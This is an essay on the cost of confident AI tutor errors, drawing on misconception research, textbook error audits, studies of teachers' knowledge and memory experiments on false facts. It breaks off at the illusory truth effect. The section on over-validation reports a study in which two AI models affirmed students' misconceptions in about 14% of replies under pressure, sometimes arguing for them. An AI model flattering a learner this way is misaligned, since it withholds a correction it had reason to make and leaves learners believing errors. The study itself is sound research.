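# The lasting cost of confident errors when AI explains concepts to learners

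## Misconceptions, conceptual change and the kinds of error an explainer can make

An AI tutor is a program, today usually a chat-based large language model, that explains school or university subjects and responds to a learner's questions and work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, cite surveys in which up to 90% of students use language models for everyday learning tasks. The models sometimes explain a concept wrongly, in the same fluent and assured tone they use when they are right. How much harm this does is mainly a question about learners, and much of the relevant research comes from educational psychology and is older than AI tutors.

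Suppose a learner asks why summer is warm, and the tutor answers that the Earth's orbit brings it closer to the Sun in summer. The real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23 degrees, which gives each hemisphere more direct sunlight and longer days for half of the year. The distance does change, by about 3%, but the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. The learner has little reason to doubt the tutor's answer. Shipway (2021), in *Danger, Misconception Ahead!*, links the distance idea to the familiar experience of huddling closer to a heat source, and adds that no obvious evidence contradicts it.

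Some weeks later a geography exercise asks what season it is in Buenos Aires in July. The learner reasons that the whole Earth is near the Sun in July, so it must be summer there too, and the teacher marks this wrong. The learner could now give up the distance idea, keep it and memorise the southern hemisphere as an exception, or decide that the tilt warms one hemisphere by bringing it nearer to the Sun. The last explanation gives the right answer for Buenos Aires, but its mechanism is wrong because the tilt changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun by only a few thousand kilometres out of 150 million, which is too little to cause the seasons.

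Real students make repairs like these. For the film *A Private Universe* (1988), Schneps and Sadler asked graduating Harvard seniors what causes the seasons, and the seniors confidently answered that it was Earth's changing distance from the Sun. Ninth graders at a nearby school gave the same explanation. Students who tested the idea and saw it fail often let it go, but some blended it with what they were learning or went back to it entirely.

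A misconception is a wrong idea about a concept that a learner holds as true and reasons from. The distance idea is a misconception because the learner used it to make a prediction about a city that the tutor never mentioned. A student who knows the multiplication table but writes 7 × 8 = 54 has made a slip, and will usually fix it on a second look. A student who has never heard of the Earth's axis has a gap in knowledge. Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, explains that filling a gap means adding knowledge, while correcting a misconception requires conceptual change, which means revising a wrong idea the student already has. Chi acknowledges that students pick up such ideas in school as well as from everyday experience. Majidy (2025), in *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*, sorted 126 studies and lists teachers, textbooks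 and videos among the origins of misconceptions, along with poor teaching methods and the students' own reasoning.

### How wrong ideas change

The best-known account of conceptual change comes from Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), who modelled students on scientists. Much of the time, they argued, a student uses existing concepts to deal with something new, which they called assimilation. When the existing concepts fail, the student has to replace or reorganise them. They called this accommodation and gave four conditions for it:

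1. The student is dissatisfied with the existing conception, typically after collecting puzzles that it cannot solve.
2. The new conception is intelligible, so that the student can see how it would order experience.
3. It is plausible at first sight: it looks able to solve the old puzzles and fits with the student's other knowledge.
4. It is fruitful, in that it opens up new areas of inquiry.

The first condition calls for puzzles like Buenos Aires in July, though one puzzle may not be enough. Reading a correct explanation may also change little. In the interviews about special relativity, one student readily repeated a written account of clock synchronization but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. A physics instructor who read the same passage remembered less of the wording because he was looking for a way to fix his own solution.

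Posner and colleagues treated learning as a rational activity in which students judge ideas on the available evidence. For Chi, the difficulty depends on the kind of wrong idea the student holds. The simplest kind is a false belief, a single wrong statement such as "the heart re-oxygenates blood" (the lungs do). Contradicting a false belief works fairly well. *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (Chi, 2008) describes twelve eighth graders who together held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulatory system. After reading a text that contradicted those beliefs, they correctly revised 71% of them.

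A flawed mental model is a set of wrong assumptions that fit together and yield consistent predictions. Blood circulates in two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, but many students picture only one, from the heart to the body and back. Five of eight such students reached the correct model after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Students can also learn many true facts and keep the wrong model. Among 22 students with the one-loop model, the number of correct beliefs about circulation ranged from five to 35. A student can read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and assume that this blood supplies the lungs with oxygen, as it would any other organ. The theory that the seasons depend on Earth's distance from the Sun fits Chi's description of a flawed model well, since it implies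 that the whole planet has the same season at once.

According to Chi, the hardest misconceptions to correct are category mistakes, in which a student assigns a concept to the wrong kind of thing. Students often treat force or heat as a substance that an object can hold and use up, when physicists treat them as processes. Telling a student that a thrown ball contains no force does not help much, because it still implies that force is something a ball might contain. Children learn that a whale is a mammal when someone tells them, because they already have the category "mammal". Many physics students lack the category they need and do not realise that they have to switch categories.

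diSessa (2014), in *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, rejects a premise that many accounts share, namely that a student's wrong ideas form a coherent whole. On the view known as "knowledge in pieces", untutored physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, which diSessa calls p-prims. One of them is that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. Each piece is sound in some situations, and which piece a student uses depends heavily on how someone frames the question. Asked about a ball thrown upward, students often describe an upward force from the hand that fades until gravity balances it. Physicists recognise only gravity once the ball has left the hand, but diSessa notes that the fading "force" closely resembles momentum, so a teacher can build on it. Confronting and replacing hundreds of such ideas one by one is, in diSessa's judgment, implausible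 as a way to teach. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) hold the opposing view, that untutored physics is a relatively coherent "framework theory" with basic principles that science violates.

Classroom results have not settled this dispute. By diSessa's own count, almost every reported teaching method inspired by conceptual change works, and none is unquestionably superior.

### Old ideas beside correct ones

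Andrew Shtulman, a psychologist at Occidental College, has argued that students keep their old idea even after they learn the correct one. In the first large test, described in Scientific American, Shtulman and Valcarcel had 150 college students judge 200 scientific statements as fast as they could. Students were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements such as "the Earth orbits the Sun" than on closely matched intuitive ones such as "the Moon orbits the Earth". Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction* quotes Shtulman as saying that scientific knowledge masks the earlier intuition rather than replacing it. Shtulman and Harrington later compared 104 younger adults with 48 older ones and concluded that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science that contradicts them.

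Experts show the pattern too. Shtulman and Young (2023), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, review studies in which biologists hesitated over whether plants are alive and science professors were slower to agree that air consists of matter than that rocks do. They caution that many of the questions lay outside the experts' own specialisms. They also had 138 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial cut the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements from 10% to 4% on the topic it covered, but had no effect on speed. Across the experiment, students took about 120 milliseconds longer to answer correctly when a statement was counterintuitive. That delay shrank only slightly, and by the same amount on the topic they had not studied, which suggests that the improvement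 came from practice with the task.

A delay of a tenth of a second is harmless in itself, but it is a sign that the old idea still competes with the correct one, and that a person may fall back on the old idea when hurried or distracted. So a learner who passes a test after correction may still have the misconception.

### When the wrong idea comes from instruction

Researchers developed these accounts mainly to explain ideas that students bring to class from everyday life. The accounts lead to different expectations for an idea that a tutor supplies.

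On Posner and colleagues' account, learners with no rival conception to give up easily accept a fluent wrong explanation, because it already seems intelligible and plausible. They then have to become dissatisfied with it before they will accept the correct one. On Chi's account, the origin of an idea hardly matters. Learners should give up a false belief from a tutor when it is contradicted, as they would any other false belief, but a tutor who describes heat as a substance should do lasting damage. On diSessa's account, much would depend on whether the learner's intuitions support the error. They do support the idea that the seasons come from changes in Earth's distance from the Sun, because fires are warmer close up. Less everyday experience supports the idea that the seasons come from changes in the Sun's brightness, so a learner taught that explanation might recall it only when a question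 resembled the original lesson.

So the accounts largely agree that a stray wrong fact should be easy to correct and a wrong explanation that matches intuition should be hard. They differ on wrong explanations in subjects where learners have few intuitions. Chi would expect these to resist correction if they put a concept in the wrong category, while diSessa would expect them to be fragile. The experiments on coexistence don't resolve this disagreement, because they studied intuitions that people form in childhood and use for years. They did not test whether a single bad explanation leaves a comparable trace.

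*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) provides direct evidence that instruction can produce or strengthen a misconception. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos, each just over two minutes long, with the same narrator, animations and closing task. One correctly presented force as the cause of acceleration. The other taught that moving objects store force, and that a golf ball stops rolling once its stored force runs out. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers, most with little background in physics, to one video or the other. Average agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 to 0.65 after the wrong video, but only from 0.33 to 0.35 after the correct one.

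These figures also illustrate two common measures in research on learning. A learning gain is a learner's score after instruction minus their score before it. The average gain in correct knowledge of force was 0.18 with the correct video and 0.02 with the wrong one. An effect size (d or g) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The groups' average final misconception scores differ by 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the effect size is about 1.8, which is very large for an educational experiment.

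Some of that size comes from the design. The researchers matched the test closely to the videos, and the wrong video taught an idea that everyday experience already favours, especially in German, where people also use the word for force loosely to mean power or energy. The experiment shows that beginners adopt a wrong explanation from a source that looks competent. It doesn't measure how long they would have kept it, because the researchers tested the students straight afterwards and then told them that the video was wrong.

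### Four kinds of explainer error

The mistakes an explainer makes differ a good deal in what they give the learner to work with.

A slip in calculation leaves the method intact. If a tutor shows how to average 4, 7 and 10 by adding them and dividing by three, but gives the answer as 8, a learner who repeats the calculation will get 7. The risk is greater for a beginner, who may invent a rule to explain the 8.

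An isolated false fact is wrong information that little else depends on. One of Chi's examples is "All blood vessels have valves", which is true of veins but not of arteries. A learner may repeat it in an exam but will seldom infer anything from it.

A wrong causal explanation gives the learner a mechanism they can apply to new questions. A learner who believes in stored force, for example, can use it to explain golf balls, bicycles and thrown stones. Each explanation is wrong, but its apparent success may make the idea more convincing.

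Over-validation means that a tutor tells a learner that wrong work or a wrong idea is right. Suppose a learner writes that a ball stops when its force is used up and adds that the class notes agree, and the tutor replies that this is a good way to think about it. Even if the tutor introduces no new error, it has withheld a correction and lent its authority to the mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci tested what happens when a scripted student pushes for agreement by misusing technical jargon, citing notes or pleading not to be told that the answer is wrong. Two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, validated the misconception in 14.1% of their replies to this pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci distinguish this from ordinary factual error because the tutor backs away from a correction it had reason to make. They also say they have not shown lasting harm to learners.

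A single reply can contain more than one kind of error. In some of their failures, the models argued fluently for the student's misconception, which added a wrong causal explanation to the over-validation.

### Whose confidence, and what decides the cost

Research on errors uses "confidence" to mean two different things. Source confidence is how sure the explainer sounds, whether that is a textbook, a teacher or an AI. Learner confidence is how sure the learner is of an answer, right or wrong. Researchers often measure learner confidence with the certainty of response index, which Majidy describes. Students rate each multiple-choice answer from 0 (a guess) to 5 (certain), and researchers read a wrong answer with a high rating as a sign of a misconception and one with a low rating as a sign of a gap in knowledge.

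Kulgemeyer and Wittwer measured how far students believed they had understood a good explanation, which is close to measuring their confidence. The two groups scored almost the same, so the students who had learned the wrong physics felt about as sure of their understanding as the others. Even accurate videos carry some of this risk. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) note in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* that explainer videos tend to leave viewers overestimating what they know. Neither result isolates the effect of an assured tone, and the 2022 experiment could not, because the same narrator voiced both videos. The hypercorrection effect, in which people correct high-confidence errors more often after feedback than low-confidence ones, also concerns the learner's confidence, so it gives no reason to think that a confident tutor does less damage.

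The cost of an error depends on four things: whether the learner notices that the explanation is wrong (detection), whether the learner accepts and uses it (adoption), how likely the learner is to still believe it after a given time, with or without correction (persistence), and what later learning builds on it. Anyone who scores a tutoring system by multiplying the number of errors of each kind by a severity weight is guessing at these four things, even if only implicitly.

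Majidy observes that students who do not yet understand a subject cannot tell a sound source from a faulty one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer criticise a German video for suggesting that a car "has" force, but by June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, with 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes, and one grateful commenter preferred it to their own teacher. Arithmetic slips are easier to catch because the learner can redo the sum. Over-validation should be among the hardest errors to notice, since the tutor is agreeing with what the learner already believes.

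How much later learning depends on an error can matter as much as how long the error lasts. In *The perils of misconceptions*, Booth describes a 1992 study in which Vosniadou and Brewer asked first to fifth graders to draw the Earth. Some drew a flat, round pancake, and others drew a hollow ball with flat ground inside. Nobody had taught them either shape, but they had heard, correctly, that the Earth is round, and fitted this to their belief that the ground is flat. A learner who believes that arteries have valves will probably get one exam question wrong, but one who believes in stored force could distort correct lessons on friction, momentum and energy to fit that belief for the rest of a physics course.

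## Errors in textbooks and in teachers' own knowledge

Learners met confident wrong explanations in textbooks and classrooms long before they had AI tutors. Two teams of reviewers, one in the United States and one in England and Wales, have searched school science books for errors page by page. Other researchers have tested teachers on the same questions as their students.

### Two textbook audits

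John Hubisz, a physicist at North Carolina State University, led the American review. In *Middle-School Texts Don't Make the Grade* (2003), he describes recruiting six members of a physics teachers' committee, a parent and a recent graduate who had become a teacher. They went through the 12 most popular middle-school physical science books, recorded every error except typos, and judged none acceptable. Galley (2001), in *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds*, reports that an estimated 80% of American middle-school students used these books.

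Some of the errors could hardly mislead anyone, such as a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt with a caption about a silicon crystal. Others were isolated false statements. One book taught that people cannot hear elephant calls at about 400 hertz, which is roughly the G above middle C and easily audible.

The more worrying errors gave students a wrong mechanism. One book said that gravity on the Moon is a sixth as strong as on Earth because the Moon has a sixth of Earth's mass. The Moon has only about 1/81 of Earth's mass, but its surface gravity is as high as a sixth of Earth's because someone standing there is much closer to the centre. The Moon's radius is about 27% of Earth's, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio is (1/81) ÷ 0.27², or about 0.17. A student who applied the book's rule to Saturn, which has 95 times Earth's mass, would expect to weigh 95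 times as much there, but would weigh only slightly more at the top of Saturn's clouds than on Earth.

Hubisz published no total count of errors. In *Review of Middle School Physical Science Texts*, the report to the foundation that funded the work, Hubisz explains that a full list would have taken more than 500 pages. A total would also have been hard to interpret, because the reviewers mixed plain mistakes with matters of taste. They objected, for example, that a passenger flying over North Carolina could not recognise tobacco farms from the air. They also marked a book wrong for giving 1642 as the year of Isaac Newton's birth. Either 1642 or 1643 is defensible, because Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the calendar that England then used and on 4 January 1643 in the modern one.

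Readers disputed some of the corrections too. In a letter to Science News, Michael Tarbell objected to a reviewer's remark that gravity depends on a body's radius, arguing that only its mass and the observer's distance from its centre matter. Both were right, because for someone standing on the surface that distance is the radius.

The reviewers in England and Wales did count the errors. Chris King, an earth science educator at Keele University, published an analysis of the count in 2010 and describes the method in *A Review of the Earth Science Content of Science Textbooks in England and Wales* (2013). Five reviewers covered 51 texts for students aged 11 to 16. To agree on a standard, all five first assessed the same chemistry book. Each of the other books then had one reviewer. A coordinator checked the results, and the rest of the team and the publishers could challenge them.

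For every error, the reviewer quoted the passage and wrote a correction of about the same length and reading level. This was useful because one editor had answered Hubisz's complaints about inaccuracies by saying "we have to make the science simple", and the corrections showed that accurate text could be about as short and simple.

The British team found 453 errors, an average of one per page of earth science. The worst book had 66 errors in 26 pages. King then added errors from exam syllabuses, page proofs and a BBC revision website, which brought the total to 531. These were the four most common:

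| What the materials taught | Instances | What geologists hold | King's comparison from another science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathering and erosion are the same | 37 | Weathering breaks rock down in place, and erosion carries the pieces away | Confusing salt dissolving in water with chalk "dissolving" in acid |
| The mantle is liquid | 35 | The mantle is almost entirely solid, though it flows very slowly, as glacier ice does | Treating glass as a liquid |
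| Tectonic plates are made of crust | 25 | Plates are about 100 km thick and include the rigid top of the mantle | Thinking that a leaf has only one type of cell |
| Pressure alone turns sediment into rock | 23 | Most sediments also need a natural mineral cement | Thinking that plants need only light for photosynthesis |

King's category of "errors/oversimplifications" is broad. It includes three misspellings of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, and a claim that the stones of Stonehenge are granite counts as much as a claim that the mantle is liquid. The mantle error is more likely to damage later learning. Geologists know that the mantle is solid because S waves, a type of earthquake wave, pass through it and cannot pass through a liquid. S waves do not pass through the outer core, which is how geologists know it is liquid. A student who already believes that the mantle is liquid cannot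 make sense of this evidence.

In the last column, King tries to convey how serious each error is by comparison. These comparisons are an early form of severity rating, but they are based on an expert's judgment of the science rather than on measured effects on students.

The rate of one error per page probably does not apply to school science in general. King suspects that earth science has more errors than other subjects because many textbook authors are former science teachers who never studied it.

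### From the page to the reader

Neither team of reviewers studied whether students read the errors, believed them or kept believing them. Hubisz notes that classes never cover everything in a 700-page textbook, and that students learn to read only what the teacher will test. Many of the errors on the 500-page list may therefore have had few readers.

There is better evidence on whether people notice textbook errors, and it is discouraging. In a survey of 146 science teachers who taught earth science, King found that 63% had received no education in the subject. When workshop leaders showed teachers the textbook errors, the teachers were dismayed, and King writes that they had clearly regarded textbooks as infallible. If the teachers had not noticed the errors, their students probably had not either.

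Many misconceptions in the British books are also common among college students and trainee teachers. The books may be spreading these ideas, their writers may have picked them up elsewhere, or both. For example, a teacher might learn from a book that the mantle is liquid, teach it for 20 years and then repeat the error in a new textbook.

Researchers occasionally trace a misconception to a specific feature of textbooks. In a list of misconceptions that students bring to geoscience courses, Kirkby (2008) attributes the belief that planets have strongly elliptical orbits to the many textbooks that draw the orbits at an angle to save space. A student who pictures a long, thin orbit has an extra reason to think that distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Kirkby's explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing students who saw the slanted drawing with similar students who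 saw a round one, as Kulgemeyer and Wittwer did with their two videos on force.

Hubisz makes a much larger claim, that textbooks are the most critical of the many factors behind American students' decline in physical science. In an international comparison from 1995, American fourth graders scored above average in the subject, eighth graders scored at the average, and twelfth graders came last of 21 countries. These scores cannot support Hubisz's ranking of the causes, because they would look the same if the main cause were teacher training or the choice of courses in high school. Another reader of Science News, Seth Roberts, asked whether textbooks had fewer errors in the countries whose students did better. Without an answer, the decline is weak evidence about the effect of errors.

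### What students learn from teachers who are wrong

Philip Sadler, who helped make *A Private Universe*, and his colleagues compared what individual teachers knew with what their own students learned. For *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013), they gave 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 middle-school physical science teachers and their 9,556 students. The students took the test at the start, middle and end of the school year. The teachers also predicted which wrong answer their students would choose most often.

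One question in Sadler and Sonnert's *Understanding Misconceptions* asks what has happened to the wax after a candle has burned down. Only 17% of students chose the right answer, that the wax has turned into invisible gases. Another 59% thought that it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder, and they made up 71% of the students who got the question wrong. The researchers classed a question as having a strong misconception if at least half of the wrong answers fell on one option, and 12 of the 20 questions met this test. A question about what happens to mercury when a scientist heats it into a gas did not, because the most popular wrong answer drew only 42% of the students who were wrong.

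On average, the teachers missed three questions out of 20. When they missed a question that involved a strong misconception, most of them chose the same wrong answer as their students, so teachers tend to make errors where students most need correcting. The teachers were also poor at predicting their students' mistakes, identifying the popular wrong answer on only 43% of the questions that had one.

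How much the students learned depended on the kind of question. On questions without a strong misconception, it was enough for the teacher to know the answer. Students with higher reading and mathematics scores, about three quarters of the total, gained nearly twice as much when the teacher knew the answer. The remaining students made no significant gain unless the teacher knew it.

On questions with a strong misconception, students made moderate gains only if their teacher knew both the right answer and which wrong answer was popular. Otherwise they gained little, even if the teacher knew the right answer. This makes sense if most students arrive with the misconception. A teacher who shares it fails to correct it, but so does a teacher who explains the science correctly without realising what the students believe. Students with lower reading and mathematics scores did not improve on these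 questions whatever their teacher knew, although some of them may not have taken the test seriously.

Sadler and Sonnert's group later ran a similar study in high school biology, with 29 questions, 78 teachers and 2,749 students. Again, on questions with weak misconceptions, students gained about twice as much if their teacher generally knew the answers. The researchers then analysed each question separately, with misconception strength on a continuous scale, and now found a difference between teachers who were wrong and teachers who knew only the right answer. On the questions with the strongest misconceptions, students whose teachers knew both the right answer and the popular wrong one were about 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at the end of the year than students whose teachers were wrong. Students whose teachers knew only the right answer fell about halfway between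 these two groups.

Among students in the biology study who started the year with the right answer, the chance of giving it again at the end fell by about 20% if the teacher knew the answer and by about 30% if the teacher did not. Some of these students must have guessed correctly the first time, but lucky guesses should be about as common in both groups. The larger drop is consistent with some teachers talking students out of correct ideas, which is worse than leaving a wrong idea in place.

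Both studies are correlational, and teachers who miss a question may differ from others in their training, their schools or the time they give to the topic. Sadler and Sonnert report that a teacher's knowledge of one concept did little for students' learning of another, so a teacher with a firm grasp of circuits had no particular success with chemical reactions. This makes general teaching skill a less likely explanation, since it should have helped students with both topics. But teachers may also spend more time on the topics they understand, and then their students would learn more about those topics even if no teacher said anything false.

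The researchers also did not record any lessons. They know that a teacher chose a wrong answer on a test in the autumn, but not whether the teacher taught it or looked up the correct answer before class. They last tested the students at the end of the year, so the studies cannot show how long any harm lasted.

### Effects that last into adulthood

The economist Benjamin Arold followed the effects of school science over a longer period in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2022). Each American state sets science standards, which list what public schools should teach. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. Arold uses a score for this coverage that runs from 0 (none or unscientific) to 1 (very comprehensive). He compares students who entered high school just before a change in their state's standards with those who entered just after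 it, and then compares that difference with the trend in states that made no change at the time.

The comparison is fair only if the exact year of a change is unrelated to the students. Arold argues that the timing depended largely on the political calendar, such as when a governor came up for election or a board member's term ended. As a check, Arold tested outcomes that the changes should not have affected, and found no effect on students' knowledge of other scientific topics or on their religious and political attitudes as adults.

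Moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1 had three effects:

- **Knowledge.** At the end of high school, students answered 5.8 percentage points more of the questions on evolution correctly. The average was 32%.
- **Belief.** As adults, they were 33.3 points more likely to agree that humans developed from earlier species. The average was 58%.
- **Careers.** They were 0.035 points more likely to work in the life sciences. This is a tiny number because few people do, but it is 23% of the average.

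The effect on belief is surprisingly large compared with the effect on knowledge. It comes from a survey of about 1,800 people, and the p-value of 0.003 implies a margin of error of roughly 22 points, so the true effect could be between about 11 and 55 points. Most states also changed their standards by much less than the full range from 0 to 1. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Arold's 2024 article reports the same three main findings.

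The effect on belief also depended on people's religious upbringing. It was large for people from mainline Protestant families, who on average held moderate views on evolution. The effect was smaller for people from evangelical families, who mostly opposed evolution, and for people from nonreligious families, who mostly accepted it already.

Arold's study is about how well states covered evolution, not about errors in what they taught. A state with a low score usually left evolution out or dwelt on its supposed weaknesses, and no state taught an openly religious alternative, which would have been unconstitutional. The study shows that what a school teaches about one topic can affect what people believe years later, but that teaching was a whole unit of a course, with textbook chapters, lessons and exams. It would be a mistake to expect the same effect from one wrong answer by an AI tutor.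 A tutor that explained a topic wrongly throughout a course would be a closer match.

### Judging AI against the sources it replaces

These findings support a common defence of AI tutors. Its proponents argue that learners without an AI tutor rely on books and teachers that are also wrong, in some cases often, so it is unfair to hold AI to a standard that no source has met.

The defence is right that the alternatives to an imperfect tutor are also imperfect. A school deciding whether to adopt an AI tutor should compare it with what its students use now. If that is a textbook with 66 errors in 26 pages, a tutor with a fair number of errors could still be an improvement.

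However, the published figures cannot be compared directly. King counted errors per page in an unusually weak subject. Sadler and colleagues counted wrong choices on a test written to bring out misconceptions. Error rates for AI tutors are usually given per reply or per conversation. To compare the three, a researcher would have to put the same questions to each source and then test what learners believed afterwards.

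The defence also assumes that AI replaces another source. When a student asks a chatbot about the mantle after a good lesson on it, a wrong answer adds an error without removing one. But for a student with no textbook and an untrained teacher, the same chatbot may be the most accurate source available.

The fallibility of teachers and textbooks is relevant to whether a school should use an AI tutor, but it does not change how heavily an evaluator should weigh a given error. A student who learns from the tutor that the mantle is liquid will have the same trouble with S waves as a student who read it in a book.

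The research on teachers also suggests that AI tutors and teachers should not be compared on accuracy alone. On the topics with strong misconceptions, teachers who knew only the right answer were much less effective than teachers who also knew what their students were likely to get wrong. An AI tutor could make fewer factual errors than the average teacher and still be worse at correcting misconceptions, or it could be better at both.

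### Shared errors and scattered ones

A textbook error is the same for every reader, but an AI tutor may explain a concept correctly to one student and wrongly to the next. This is because a language model generates each new reply with some randomness, and the reply also depends on how the question is worded.

Suppose that 100,000 students learn about the mantle from a textbook that describes it as liquid, and another 100,000 learn about it from an AI tutor that makes this mistake in a hypothetical 2% of conversations. The textbook gives the wrong idea to everyone who reads the page, while the tutor gives it to 2,000 students, so the tutor is far safer by that measure.

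But the textbook error is much easier to find. A reviewer has to read the page only once, while someone testing the tutor would have to ask about the mantle roughly 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and then do the same for every other concept. Once a teacher knows that the book is wrong, she can correct the error for the whole class in five minutes. With the tutor, there is a 45% chance that at least one student in a class of 30 has received the wrong explanation, and the teacher has no way of knowing who.

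Publishers have not always used this advantage well. According to Wong's *Science Textbooks Fail Students*, they either dismissed the reviewers' findings or made empty promises to correct later editions. Hubisz found corrections in new printings, but often new errors too, and many schools were still using books five to ten years old. Outside pressure may work better. In *More Than Texts Need Reform in Middle Schools*, Schwartz (2003) agreed with Hubisz that several mistakes could be found on a random page, but noted that California had made significant progress on its textbooks in 2000.

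The teachers in the physical science study had taught the subject for ten years on average, and each contributed about 50 students to the study. At 50 students a year, a teacher who never discovers their own misconception would teach it to about 500 students over ten years, usually with no written record for a reviewer to check.

Language models learn from human writing, including popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may repeat it in most conversations. Such an error could reach more learners than an error in any textbook. But it would also be easier to find than an occasional error, and the developer could correct it for all users at once, without waiting for schools to replace old textbooks.

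When errors are scattered, other sources are likely to contradict them. A student whose tutor has made an unusual mistake may hear the right explanation in class, read it in a book or lose a mark in an exam. None of these will help when everyone shares the error. King's team found the claim that plates are pieces of crust in an exam syllabus as well as in textbooks. *Error carried forward* (Marshall, 2022) describes an exam question for 13- and 14-year-olds in which a compass needle next to a current-carrying coil stops deflecting when a scientist removes the coil's iron core, and students had to explain why. The coil would still have a magnetic field without the core, only a weaker one, so a student who understood the physics would have had to explain something that does not happen.

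## Laboratory studies of false facts: how they are learned and how they return after correction

Psychologists who study memory can measure how an error affects people, which the textbook audits did not do. They can plant an error, test people before and after they see it, and compare them with people who never saw it. Most of these experiments use isolated facts, such as who invented the light bulb. Chi would expect false beliefs about such facts to be the easiest to correct, so any lasting effect here would suggest that wrong explanations have lasting effects too.

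### False facts in stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that contained claims about the real world, some correct and some false. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test and gave some of the false claims as answers, which people who had not read them rarely did. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

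The readers knew they were using the stories, but reading a false fact still made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes a newer study with the same pattern for repeated claims. If a source turns out to be unreliable, a learner who believes they always knew an idea may not think to discard it along with the source.

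When the researchers tested people again a week later, the stories had the most influence on questions also asked in the first session. Giving a false answer once probably served as practice. If so, using a tutor's wrong explanation in that evening's homework will help a learner remember it.

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory of Fictional Information* that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory. However, people can learn false facts from other kinds of text as well as from fiction. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, people picked up more errors from a plain list of sentences than from a story.

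In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried to make readers more careful. They first warned readers that the stories contained errors, but this did not reduce how many errors readers picked up. They then warned everyone and simplified some of the stories to a sixth-grade level, to leave the college students more attention for checking, but this did not help either. Readers picked up fewer errors only when they had to check for a mistake after every sentence, and they still picked up some. Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work reports that readers repeated about 5% of errors on the test after recognising them as errors while reading. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much more like the warning that failed than the sentence-by-sentence check.

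### Why knowing the right answer is weak protection

People can pick up these errors even when they already know the correct facts. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked participants general knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. Someone might correctly name Edison as the inventor of the light bulb and then read a story that credited Franklin. On the later test, participants gave the stories' answers to questions they had previously answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

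The participants may still have known the right answer. Readers have to bring a fact to mind to check a sentence against it, and those following a plot may never do so. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes a model in which readers automatically compare each sentence with whatever it reactivates in their memory. Knowledge that the sentence does not reactivate strongly enough plays no part in the check. Readers may miss the error in "Franklin" because he was also an American inventor known for his work on electricity, but most would probably notice "Mozart".

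Abendroth and Richter asked people to judge true and false claims about contested topics such as biofuels, and people made more mistakes on false claims that agreed with their own views. The pattern held in a larger experiment with 226 participants that took prior knowledge into account. A false explanation that matches a learner's intuition, such as the idea that summer happens because the Earth is nearer the Sun, should therefore be harder to recognize as false than a random false fact.

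Having recently studied the right answer seems to protect people from learning errors more than being able to recall it does. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, participants read questions with their correct answers either a few minutes or a week before they read misleading stories. In two further experiments, they had to recall the answers themselves. Only recent study protected them. A student who has just read a correct textbook page may therefore be better able to catch a tutor's mistake than one who got the question right in class last month.

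### Wrong options in tests

Multiple-choice tests show students several false answers for every true one. Roediger and Marsh measured the effect in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing* (2005). Participants took a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test on which they had to supply the answers themselves. Taking the first test helped a great deal overall, but it helped less when the questions had offered more wrong options, and participants then gave more of those wrong options as answers. They had been told not to guess on the second test, so they presumably believed many of these answers.

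The same thing happens with real exam questions. In *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger tested high school students and undergraduates on retired biology, chemistry and history questions from an American college admissions test. They trace the harm in earlier studies to students who chose a wrong option and kept believing it was right, which in the terms used for tutors means adopting an error rather than merely seeing it.

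In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the final test after a week. Both the benefit and the harm had shrunk but not disappeared. Telling students the right answers reduces the harm. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, students who received feedback, immediately or later, gave fewer of the wrong options on a delayed test than students who received none.

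Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) review this work in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* and conclude that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm from the false facts that students learn. The benefits of an AI tutor that is right most of the time could likewise outweigh the harm from its errors. But tests help largely by making students recall things, which a tutor that simply explains does not do.

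### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of trivia statements that few of them could verify, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the ratings of the old statements and the new ones.

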